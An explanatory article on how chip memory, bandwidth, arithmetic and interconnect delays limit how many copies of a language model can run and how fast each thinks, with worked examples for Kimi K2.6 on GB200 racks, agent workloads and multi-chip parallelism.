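# How hardware limits the speed and the number of running AI copies

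## What is a running copy of an AI, and what hardware does it occupy?

The AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that write text (answers, computer code, plans) one small piece at a time. A company that has trained such a model can run many copies at once, so that one copy debugs a program while another answers a customer. All the copies share the same stock of specialised chips, which limits both how many can run and how fast each one works. There is a trade-off between number and speed, because a chip that helps one copy run faster has less time for the others.

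Forecasts of rapid AI progress often rest on estimates of how many copies of an AI can run and how fast. In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of its best model at 30 times human thinking speed by March 2027. To judge whether real chips could support that many copies at that speed, we need to know what hardware a copy occupies and what "human thinking speed" means.

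### Weights, tokens and chips

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights anyone can download, has about a trillion of them. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, they fill 500 gigabytes. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses this figure to estimate how much text the world's AI chips could produce.

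Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. As a rule of thumb, four tokens make about three words. To produce one token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

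Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips that do many of these multiplications in parallel. Each has arithmetic units and, next to them, a memory that holds the weights. A chip's speed therefore depends on how many multiplications it can do per second and on its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can move numbers from memory to the arithmetic units. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, holds 80 gigabytes and moves about 3.3 terabytes a second, so it needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*.

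Kimi K2.6 does not fit on one H100, so operators spread models of its size over several chips with fast links between them. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 newer chips with a combined memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second. In theory, it could read Kimi's 500 gigabytes of weights in a little under a millisecond.

### One copy writes in sequence, many copies write side by side

Running a model has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the input, such as a question or a set of program files. The whole input is available from the start, so the chips can process all its tokens in parallel, and the speed of their arithmetic is usually the limit. They also store intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, so they don't have to process the same text again at each later step.

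The second stage is decode, in which the model writes. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes it as "inherently sequential at the token level". The hundredth token depends on the ninety-ninth, so the model can't compute it first. Some methods guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses together, but this only partly relaxes the constraint. At every step the chips must fetch the weights and the copy's record from memory again, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains. They do rather little arithmetic with each number they fetch, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode. Measurements in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) support this, showing that computing power limited prefill while memory bandwidth limited decode.

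Most of what people loosely call an AI's thinking is decode. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that such workloads spend nearly all their time in decode.

Different copies don't depend on each other in this way. A copy debugging a program doesn't need the output of a copy answering a customer, so the chips can advance both in the same step. Once the weights have been read from memory, the arithmetic units can use them for every waiting copy. If a model nearly filled an H100's memory, each read of the weights would take 24 milliseconds and produce one token for a single copy, limiting it to about 42 tokens a second. Ten copies could each generate close to 42 tokens a second from the same reads, provided their records fit in the remaining memory.

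A replica is one set of weights on a group of chips. Each copy running on it is one stream of text with its own context. Copies share the replica's chips, and each takes up some memory for the record of its context and a share of each processing step. The total number of copies is the number of replicas times the number of copies each replica serves.

The number of running copies can be far larger than the number of times the model's weights fit in memory. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, considers 1,000 chips of a kind that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory, and the model's 10 trillion weights take up 5 terabytes, so the weights would fit three times on each chip, or 3,000 times in all. Dean instead loads the weights once per chip and gives most of the remaining memory to the records of running copies, which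 leaves room for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in all. The chip is hypothetical, but the same method of counting works for existing hardware.

### What makes a copy expensive

A copy can use a lot of computing resources because its model is large, because it writes many tokens for each task, or because it writes them fast. These factors do not all reduce the number of copies in the same way.

Larger models cost more to run per token, because the chips have more weights to fetch and multiply. (Many current models, including Kimi K2.6, are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for any one token but must keep all of them in memory.) OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6, which was priced at $4 per million output tokens. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. That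 would leave a nearly fourfold gap in cost, from which Epoch AI infers that GPT-5.5 is a much larger model. Because Epoch AI inferred size from price, the comparison is weak evidence of how much size adds to cost, though there is no doubt that larger models cost more.

Using more tokens per task reduces the number of tasks that copies finish in a day, but it hardly reduces the number of copies that can run at once. A copy that thinks for longer needs more bandwidth at any given moment only to the extent that its record grows. METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which Epoch AI prices at $1 to $10.

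Running a model faster costs more, even when the model and task stay the same. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, benchmarks models on real hardware. On GB200 racks serving Kimi models, it put the cost of a million tokens at $0.06 when each user received 64 tokens a second, $0.33 at 103 and $0.70 at 141. Slightly more than doubling the speed therefore raised the cost nearly twelvefold. The cost of a task is its number of tokens times the cost of each, so the cost increases from a larger model, longer thinking and higher speed multiply together.

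### Thinking speed in human terms

Tokens per second mean little to most people, so forecasters often give AI speeds as multiples of the speed of human thought. But nobody has a good measurement of that speed in words.

Epoch AI assumes 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second and 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day. The same figure appears in a 2023 forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, and goes back to Korba's *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990). Korba had people solve verbal problems silently, report the clipped inner speech they had used, and then expand it into full statements of their reasoning. The clipped version ran at 380 words a minute and the expanded one at roughly 4,200. Both rates rely on the subjects' own reports of their inner speech. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel's *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (2016) also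 found inner speech to be faster than speech aloud, but cautioned that self-timed rates still need checking against physical measurements. The 2023 forecast uses 380 partly because people read and listen at similar rates.

AI 2027 assumes a faster human thinking speed. Dean equates 50 times that speed with 500 words a second, which makes the human rate 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. The table compares each estimate of human speed with a copy that writes 100 tokens a second, counting four tokens as three words.

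| Human yardstick | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Copy at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 28 times human speed |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 15 times |
| Clipped inner speech (Epoch AI's choice) | 380 | 8.4 | 12 times |
| Listening to speeded-up speech | 400 | 8.9 | 11 times |
| AI 2027's assumption | 600 | 13.3 | 7.5 times |
| Expanded inner speech | 4,200 | 93 | 1.1 times |

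The two conventions forecasters use for human speed differ by a factor of 1.6. AI 2027's copies, which run at 30 times human speed, would count as 47 times human speed under Epoch AI's convention, at the same token rate. Using expanded inner speech as the benchmark would remove most of the advantage. The conversion from tokens to words is also uncertain. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* uses a ratio of four tokens to three words but says two tokens per word might be more realistic, which would lower every multiple in the last column by a third.

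The popular comparison between a GPU's clock speed and a synapse's firing rate is much worse than any of these. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that nothing useful happens in one clock tick. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second and a synapse fires at most about a hundred times, but this doesn't mean that AIs think millions of times faster than people. On Nvidia's A100, even a small matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,000 ticks, and a typical model needs around 200 multiplications in sequence for each token.

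Even an accurate figure for tokens per second doesn't measure the quality of the output. In the 2023 forecast's timings of Pythia, a family of open models, the smallest model, with 70 million weights, generated text almost 18 times as fast as the one with 12 billion. A developer can nearly always increase speed by making the model smaller or shallower and accepting worse output.

The figure also doesn't measure work done. Models are wordy, and one of their tokens often achieves less than a token's worth of human thought, though in some tasks it achieves more. GPT-5, for example, translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would imply. The METR tasks give a sense of how much this matters. At 100 tokens a second, nominally 12 times the speed of human thought, a copy that needs 100,000 tokens for an hour of human work finishes in 17 minutes, between three and four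 times as fast as a person. A copy that needs a million tokens takes nearly three hours, which is about a third as fast as a person.

For the same reason, one copy does not equal one worker. AI 2027 assumes that each of its "superhuman coders" uses the equivalent of about eight running copies.

### From throughput to a number of copies

Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a group of chips produces for all the copies it serves. Thinking speed is what one copy gets. If every copy runs at the same speed, then

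**number of copies = total throughput ÷ thinking speed of one copy.**

The number of copies a set of chips can run is, by definition, their total throughput divided by the speed of each copy. Chips that produce a million tokens a second can run 10,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. Total throughput falls as the operator runs each copy faster, so the calculation has to use the throughput the chips can reach at the chosen speed.

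Dean calculates that 1,000 hypothetical chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or about 20 million tokens a second in total. At 1,350 tokens a second each, the same chips could run only 1,000 copies, and the total would fall to 1.35 million. Dividing the original total by the faster speed would give far too many copies, nearly 15,000. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the links between chips cause no delay.

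The SemiAnalysis benchmarks show the same pattern on real hardware. Output per chip fell from 8,980 to 733 tokens a second as the speed for each user rose from 64 to 141, which explains the twelvefold rise in cost. Such output totals can include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so dividing them by the speed per user may overstate the number of copies at either speed.

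## How many copies can share one rack of chips?

A rack of 72 chips can run about 11,000 copies of a model or about 300 at the same thinking speed, depending mostly on how much text each copy has in its context. Both numbers come from Epoch AI's model of inference for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. The same calculation applies to any other model and chip, with different numbers.

Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. The rack can do 720 quadrillion four-bit operations a second and has 13.4 terabytes of memory, which it can read at 576 terabytes a second. In this calculation, each copy reads 8,000 tokens of input and writes 1,000 tokens of output. Epoch AI assumes that the chips can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines the speed.

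### Arithmetic, weights and KV caches

Each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 64 billion operations per token. At the rack's full speed, these take 0.09 microseconds per token, or 0.7 milliseconds for the 8,000 input tokens. The model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, an operation known as attention, which brings the arithmetic of prefill to about 1 millisecond per copy. Writing the 1,000 output tokens takes another 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds of arithmetic.

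Reading all 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds a step, or 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. The copies share each read, so this time is the same for a hundred copies as for a thousand.

Each copy has its own KV cache, which the chips must read separately. Kimi's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token of context. A copy has an average of 8,500 tokens in context while it writes its answer, so its cache takes up about 0.3 gigabytes. Reading that cache 1,000 times adds about half a millisecond per copy.

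| Work needed for each copy to write 1,000 tokens | Time on the whole rack, for B copies |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic for reading 8,000 tokens of input | 1.0 × B milliseconds |
| Arithmetic for writing 1,000 tokens | 0.3 to 0.5 × B milliseconds |
| Fetching the weights from memory | 868 milliseconds, whatever B is |
| Fetching the KV caches from memory | 0.5 × B milliseconds |

### Why batching helps, and where it stops helping

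With 100 copies on the rack, fetching data takes 918 milliseconds and arithmetic takes at most 150, so the arithmetic units are idle more than four fifths of the time. The rack produces 100,000 tokens in those 918 milliseconds, or about 109,000 a second. At this point, adding copies takes almost no extra time. Operators use some of the spare arithmetic capacity to process the input of the next copies while the current ones write, a technique called chunked prefill.

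Each new copy adds 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic (taking the higher figure for writing) but only 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic, so arithmetic catches up eventually. The two are equal when

**1.5 × B = 868 + 0.5 × B,**

which gives B ≈ 870. At that point the rack produces 667,000 tokens a second. With twice as many copies it still produces 667,000, and each copy gets half the speed.

Epoch AI calculates that the arithmetic for writing takes 0.3 milliseconds but then uses 0.5 in the sum above. Recalculating from the model's dimensions gives 0.3 if the chips do attention at their eight-bit speed, as Epoch AI says it assumes, and 0.5 if they do it at half that speed. With 0.3, the gain from batching stops at about 1,090 copies instead of 870.

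With 25,000 tokens of input, Epoch AI puts the stopping point at about 130 copies. The arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the input's length, so fewer copies are enough to fill the time that the chips spend fetching weights. Longer inputs clearly lower the stopping point, but the exact number is again uncertain, and the simplified formulas give between 160 and 280. The stopping point is where two large quantities are equal, and a small change in either moves it a long way.

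Beyond 870 copies, adding more does not increase the rack's total output. At 870, each copy would write more than 700 tokens a second in this idealised calculation, and an operator who accepts slower copies can run many more.

### What measured racks do

No real rack reaches these speeds. Epoch AI adjusted three quantities in its formulas to match 111 benchmark runs of Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. In the resulting fit, the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each step took an extra 5 milliseconds regardless of the number of copies. The 30% is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it also accounts for the time that chips spend sending data to one another, which the formulas leave out.

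These corrections lower the rack's estimated output from an ideal 640,000 tokens a second to about 400,000. (The article also gives 610,000 for the ideal. Both figures allow for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead.) Epoch AI assumes that the slowest speed users find acceptable is 35 tokens a second, which is roughly the speed of Moonshot's own service and about four times Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thinking. At 35 tokens a second each, the rack can run roughly 11,000 copies (400,000 ÷ 35).

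The corrections also raise the number of copies at which batching stops helping. Fetching the weights at 30% of the rated bandwidth takes 2.9 milliseconds a step instead of 0.87, and the extra 5 milliseconds brings the time that all copies share to nearly 8 milliseconds. It takes far more copies to make each one's share of that time small. Under the corrected formulas, without speculative decoding, output still rises past 10,000 copies, so a rack running only 870 would produce far less than it could.

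Measured throughput is lower than Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 tokens a second. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X*, a GB200 rack with the same mix of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out handles 13,143 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second. Only one in nine of those tokens is output, so the rack's 72 chips together write about 105,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 2,100 copies at that speed, compared with 8,000 under Epoch AI's figure.

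Part of the gap may exist because Epoch AI had to extrapolate. It says the highest-throughput runs it could use came from systems much smaller than a full rack. The benchmark measures what engineers have achieved so far with particular software, and running each copy more slowly would raise the rack's total output somewhat. Even if total output were no higher at 35 tokens a second per copy than at 50, the rack would support 3,000 copies. For short contexts, 11,000 copies is therefore an optimistic estimate and 3,000 a cautious one.

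### Why long contexts leave room for so few

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input, and scaled it up to all 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Dividing the totals by the number of racks gives the average output per rack. The GB300 is somewhat faster, so these averages slightly overstate the GB200's output. The last column, which was calculated separately, shows how many KV caches would fit in a GB200 rack's memory next to one set of weights.

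| Input per copy | Size of one KV cache | Output per rack, tokens a second | Copies at 35 tokens a second | KV caches that fit in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.3 GB | 400,000 | 11,000 | 43,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.9 GB | 125,000 | 3,600 | 14,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 10,000 | 300 | 2,900 |

Sixteen times as much input cuts the number of copies to about a fortieth. Arithmetic sets the limit in this calculation, since the rack's memory could hold nearly ten times as many KV caches as there are copies. By the same formulas, a copy that reads 128,000 tokens and writes 1,000 needs about 60 milliseconds of the rack's arithmetic, including about 57 to read the input.

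Chat sessions mostly have short contexts. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models, showing that the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Agents, which work through long tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line or web search, have much longer contexts. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, collected 153,951 model calls from ten months of everyday work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median call had 86,000 tokens in context with Codex and 123,000 with Claude Code. LMCache (2026), which makes software for storing KV caches, found that the median Claude Code conversation in a collection of 739 lasted an hour and grew from 20,000 to 115,000 tokens.

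On these figures, a rack that could hold 11,000 chats could hold only a few hundred agents. But Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the model reads the whole input from scratch, and agents don't work that way.

### What agents reuse

An agent calls the model repeatedly, and each input is the earlier transcript with a short addition at the end, such as a test result. If the chips have kept the KV cache from the previous call, they only need to process the addition. In the traffic that Zhang and Cao collected, the median call added about 1,400 characters, and 94.1% of all input tokens came from a cache. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running models, reports similar figures for AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from recorded coding sessions. The median AgentX call has 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, and more than 96% of the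 input is already cached.

With 94.1% of a 128,000-token input in the cache, the chips have only about 7,500 new tokens to read, and the arithmetic for the whole exchange falls from about 60 milliseconds to about 9. Memory bandwidth then becomes the bottleneck. The chips still have to read all 4.5 gigabytes of a copy's KV cache for every token it writes, which takes 26 milliseconds per thousand tokens at 30% of the rated bandwidth. With these numbers, Epoch AI's corrected formulas give about 800 copies per rack at 35 tokens a second, and more with speculative decoding. That is well over twice the 300 in the table, but still less than a tenth of the number of chats.

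*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) supports the idea that the bottleneck moves. With caching switched on, the agents in the study spent 91.0 to 98.6% of their model time on decode and the rest on prefill. These measurements also help explain Epoch AI's remark that long-context work is especially limited by memory. The remark is right for an agent in the middle of a task, although Epoch AI's own formulas imply the opposite for a request that starts with nothing cached.

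When a cache is lost, the model has to process the agent's whole context again. Rebuilding a cache of 128,000 tokens takes as much arithmetic as writing about 19,000 tokens at that context length. Zhang and Cao found that only 1.0 to 3.6% of calls arrived with nothing cached, for reasons such as a session just starting or the agent having condensed its history. People cause many of the losses by pausing between instructions, which doesn't happen when an agent works without a person. The median pause was 3.6 to 6.4 minutes, and about 55% of the pauses in Claude Code lasted longer than the five minutes that providers keep a cache by default.

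### What agents hold while they wait

An agent waiting for a tool does no arithmetic and uses no memory bandwidth, but it still occupies memory, because its KV cache has to be kept somewhere until the tool finishes. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a waiting agent's cache as taking up GPU memory that nobody is using.

More agents can therefore share a rack when some of them are waiting. If agents spent half their time waiting, a rack that can advance 800 copies at once would serve about 1,600 agents. The rack can't serve more than 2,900 agents, because its memory only holds that many caches.

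How long agents wait depends on the tools they use. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* draws its tool delays from recorded ones, which range from under a tenth of a second to five seconds, with a median of about one. At 35 tokens a second, writing the 444 tokens of a typical AgentX call takes 13 seconds, so a one-second delay adds little. According to *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess*, most of the waiting comes from a few long calls, such as installing software, compiling a program or running a full set of tests. An agent that launches an experiment and waits an hour for the result would be idle nearly all the time, so keeping its cache on the chips would waste memory.

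*TripleKV* (2026) compares three ways of handling idle caches. The vLLM software moves an idle cache to the server's ordinary memory or disk and fetches it back when the agent's next request arrives, so the agent waits for the transfer. TokenCake fetches the cache back shortly before the tool's predicted finish time. The agent can then start on time, but reserving memory for it early may delay another agent. Continuum leaves the cache on the chips throughout, which avoids the transfer but uses the most memory. None of these methods removes the limit, and *CacheWise* (2026) predicts that with many long sessions in progress, the caches together will exceed the chips' memory.

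SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a test around that limit. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips ran 384 recorded agent sessions at once. The chips' memory had room for KV caches covering about 43 million tokens, or 112,000 per session, and 91% of the input was already cached there. In the same test on B200 chips, which have less memory, there was room for 22 million tokens. With 196 sessions, only 73% of the input was still cached on the chips, and nearly 20% had to come from the server's slower memory.

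At the density of the B300 test, 72 chips would hold about 3,500 sessions. This is more than the table's figure for Kimi on a GB200 rack, but the B300 has 50% more memory, the test used a different model, and some of the sessions were waiting for tools at any given moment. The number also doesn't measure how fast each session ran. For agents with long contexts, a rack can probably run several hundred at once at 35 tokens a second each, and hold a few thousand in memory.

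### How the design of the model changes the count

These numbers would be far lower for a trillion-weight model without Kimi K2.6's compressed KV cache and sparse set of weights.

In the original form of attention, the KV cache holds a separate set of numbers for each of the model's attention heads, which are parts of a layer that look back over the text in parallel. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) lists 61 layers with 64 heads each. With 256 numbers per head, a full cache would need 16,384 numbers per layer for every token. Kimi uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses them into fewer than 600. Without it, one copy with 128,000 tokens in view would need about 128 gigabytes instead of 4.5, and the whole rack would hold about 100 such copies. Even with short contexts, the time spent reading the caches would cut the 11,000 copies to about 400. The method makes the chips do three to four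 times as much arithmetic for attention when they write, which is worthwhile as long as memory is the bottleneck and the chips can handle the extra arithmetic.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor model released in the summer of 2026, goes further. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* infer from Moonshot's earlier work that three quarters of its attention layers are "linear". Such a layer keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a record that grows with every token, so reading it takes no longer after a million tokens than after a thousand. Only the remaining quarter of the layers has a cache that grows.

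In practice the saving is smaller, because a fixed-size summary can't be rewound to an earlier point in the text. Software has to store snapshots along the way to be able to reuse part of a conversation. The vLLM software stores one every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt. The memory per agent therefore still grows with the conversation, though much more slowly.

Sparsity reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. Each of Kimi's sparse layers contains 384 blocks of weights, called experts, but sends each token through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. A model that used all trillion weights for every token would need about 30 times as much arithmetic outside attention. By the same formulas, a rack would run around 700 copies of such a model with 8,000-token inputs.

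Sparsity does much less to reduce the reading of weights. A single copy uses only 2% of the experts at each step, but different copies use different ones. If the choices were random, ten copies would use 19% of the experts between them and a hundred copies would use 88%. A rack running many copies therefore reads nearly all the weights at every step. As a result, a sparse model runs efficiently in large batches but loses much of its advantage in small ones.

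Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the cost of output tokens for smaller models on Nvidia's H100 chips. At full load with eight-bit weights, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, cost $0.21 per million output tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all of its 8 billion weights, cost $0.24. Patil takes this as a sign that the number of weights used per token matters more than the total. But with 16-bit weights, Qwen cost more than Llama ($0.36 versus $0.31), so sparse models aren't always cheaper per token.

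### The price of an empty rack

All the counts so far assume that the chips always have enough work. When they don't, the whole cost of the hardware is divided among the few copies that are running. Patil measured this effect by sending requests to the same chips at seven different rates, from one a second to 200, using three models at two levels of precision each. Every request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. Each output token cost 17.5 times as much at the lowest rate as at full load in the least affected setup, and 36.3 times as much in the most affected.

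These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights on one H100, at a rental price of $6.98 an hour.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 200 | $0.31 | 3.75 seconds |

At one request a second, the chip ran about two copies at a time and wrote about 255 tokens a second. A faster model would not have raised that number, because the request rate limited the output. Most of the spread in cost comes from renting a chip that is underused. On the older and cheaper A100, the factor was smaller, 7.0 to 11.4, and caching shared parts of the input made no difference at low load but cut the cost by 20 to 22% at 100 requests a second.

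The table also shows that the last part of the saving is hardly worth having, because going from 25 requests a second to 200 makes tokens 16% cheaper but the wait more than 30 times as long. Patil calculated the cost of staying responsive, with 99% of first tokens arriving within 0.3 seconds and later ones no more than 0.05 seconds apart. This added 13 to 91% to the lowest possible cost, depending on the model.

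Patil is a single independent researcher, and the models were small enough to run on one or two chips, so the exact factors won't carry over to a 72-chip rack, but the mechanism does. It favours large operators. A company that serves only its own staff from its own chips may have quiet nights and weekends, when the full cost of the chips is spread over a few copies. An AI developer can fill those quiet hours with research agents, which can wait a few seconds and always have more work to do.

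## Why does making one copy think faster take more hardware?

An operator can speed up a copy by running fewer copies on the same chips or by spreading the model over more chips. Both use more chip time per token. With fewer copies, each copy accounts for a larger share of the time the chips spend reading the weights. With more chips, more time goes to exchanging results between them, and beyond a certain number, adding chips slows the copy down.

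Ege Erdil of Epoch AI calculated the size of these effects in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025). The examples mostly use H100 chips and models from 2020 to 2024, so the speeds are out of date, but most of the reasoning applies to newer hardware.

### One chip

Suppose a single chip runs a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the contexts are short enough to ignore the KV caches. As in the rack example, whichever takes longer, reading the weights or doing the arithmetic, sets the pace:

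**time per token = the larger of pN ÷ B and 2Nb ÷ C**

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the number of operations the chip can do per second. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight.

Only the arithmetic grows with the batch, and it catches up with the reading at the critical batch size:

**b\* = pC ÷ 2B**

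An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so b\* is about 300. Eight-bit weights give the same b\*, because the chip reads half as many bytes and calculates twice as fast. With fewer than 300 copies, removing one doesn't speed up the others, since the chip still has to read all the weights. Adding copies beyond 300 slows every copy without making tokens cheaper. So on one chip, running about 300 copies gives both the highest speed per copy and the lowest cost per token.

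(Sparse models have a much higher critical batch size, because they need little arithmetic for the number of weights they read. For Kimi K2.6 the formula gives about 9,800 copies, and it is the arithmetic of attention and of reading the input that brings this down to the 870 of the rack example.)

A single chip can't run a large model fast. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion 16-bit weights, could reach about 200 tokens a second on an H100. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit at a few tens of tokens a second, even with the fastest GPU memory. Real chips come close to their theoretical limits. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), dense models on Nvidia's small desktop machines took 1.12 to 1.27 times the theoretical minimum time per token.

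### Many chips

To make one copy think faster, an operator splits the model's matrices across several chips. Ten chips can read the weights in a tenth of the time one chip would take. But each chip then has only part of every result, so the chips have to add up their parts and share the total, an exchange called an all-reduce, before any can start the next multiplication.

Erdil first assumes that the chips pass their results around a ring. Among r chips, it takes r − 1 hops to add up the parts and another r − 1 to pass the total back round. Each hop takes about a microsecond, even if the message is tiny. Not all the chips take part in every exchange. The most efficient way to cut up a matrix is along both its sides, like a chessboard, so with n chips only about √n have to add up their results together. A standard layer has four multiplications that must follow one another, and each needs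 an exchange. This gives

**time per token = 2D × (√n − 1) + W ÷ n**

where W is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and D is the number of exchanges per token times the time per hop.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and therefore 320 exchanges per token, so D is 0.32 milliseconds. Its 16-bit weights take up 141 gigabytes, which makes W 42.8 milliseconds. They wouldn't fit in one H100's memory, so the first row of the table is hypothetical. The last column assumes a full batch of 300 copies and adds up the time of all the chips.

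| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second for each copy | Chip time per token, compared with one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.8 ms | 23 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.7 ms | 88 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 153 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 234 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 | 14 |
| 400 | 12.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 82 | 115 |

Running a copy on eight chips instead of one makes it more than six times as fast and uses only 22% more chip time per token. As more chips are added, the time they spend exchanging data eventually outweighs the time saved by splitting the work, so a copy runs slower on 400 chips than on four.

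### The fastest possible copy

Each extra chip shortens the reading by about W ÷ n² and lengthens the exchanges by about D ÷ √n. The copy is fastest when the two are equal, which happens at

**n = (W ÷ D)^(2/3).**

Putting this number of chips back into the formula gives the shortest possible time per token:

**shortest time = 3 × D^(2/3) × W^(1/3) − 2D**

For a large model, the second term is small enough to ignore. Because of the exponents, speed then depends more on the delay per hop than on memory bandwidth. Chips with twice the memory bandwidth halve W, which cuts the time per token by only about 21%. Halving the delay per hop cuts it by 37%. To double a copy's top speed through memory alone, a chipmaker would have to raise bandwidth eightfold.

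Larger models are slower because they have more weights to read and tend to have more layers. W grows in proportion to N, and in the dense models that Erdil cites, the number of layers grows roughly with the fourth root of N. The extra weights multiply the time per token by N^(1/3) and the extra layers multiply it by N^(1/6), so the time grows with the square root of model size. A model with four times the weights runs half as fast.

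Adding layers slows a model down more than widening them does, because every layer adds exchanges. Google's PaLM models run two parts of each layer side by side instead of one after the other, which can reduce the four exchanges to two. By the formula above, that would make the fastest copy nearly 60% faster.

Erdil calculates these top speeds for H100 chips with four exchanges per layer. The last column uses the rate of 380 words a minute for human thought.

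| Model | Top speed, tokens per second | Chips needed | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 966 | 11 | 114 |
| Llama 3 70B | 234 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-3 | 148 | 42 | 18 |
| PaLM-540B | 86 | 79 | 10 |
| GPT-4 (assumed design) | 56 | 173 | 7 |

The GPT-4 design comes from a 2023 report by Patel and Wong, not from OpenAI. GPT-4's top speed is also calculated as if the chips read all its weights at each step, as they do for a large batch. Chips running a single copy of a sparse model would read far fewer weights and could run it faster.

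Most of the simplifications make the table too optimistic. It leaves out the time needed to start each exchange, ignores the KV caches, and allows numbers of chips, such as 11 or 173, that a model couldn't be split across evenly. The copies in AI 2027 write 400 tokens a second, which is 30 times human speed by that scenario's convention. Only the smallest model in the table could do that on H100s, but AI 2027 assumes later chips, which the table doesn't apply to.

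### Why the last stretch of speed costs so much

In this simple version, running a large model at top speed takes only about three times the minimum chip time per token, and 2.6 times for Llama 3 70B. This is because the chips spend about a third of their time reading weights and calculating, and the rest waiting for exchanges.

Without the delays, a speedup would take even less extra hardware. Jacob Steinhardt pointed out in 2022 that a matrix multiplication can be split in half along each of its three dimensions, which gives eight chips one piece each. The total data moved only doubles, so each chip moves a quarter of the original amount. Eight times the chips would then give four times the speed, using twice the chip time for the same work, and Epoch AI notes that an operator could repeat this indefinitely.

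Real prices rise much faster than either calculation implies. Erdil attributes the difference entirely to network bandwidth, the amount of data per second that the links between chips can carry. The simple formula includes only the delay of each message and not its size, but in every exchange the chips must send results for each copy in the batch. For a model that represents each token by 10,000 numbers, a batch of 100 copies on eight H100s adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange. Over 320 exchanges this adds about 5 milliseconds, more than the 4.3 milliseconds that is the total time per token at top speed in the simple formula.

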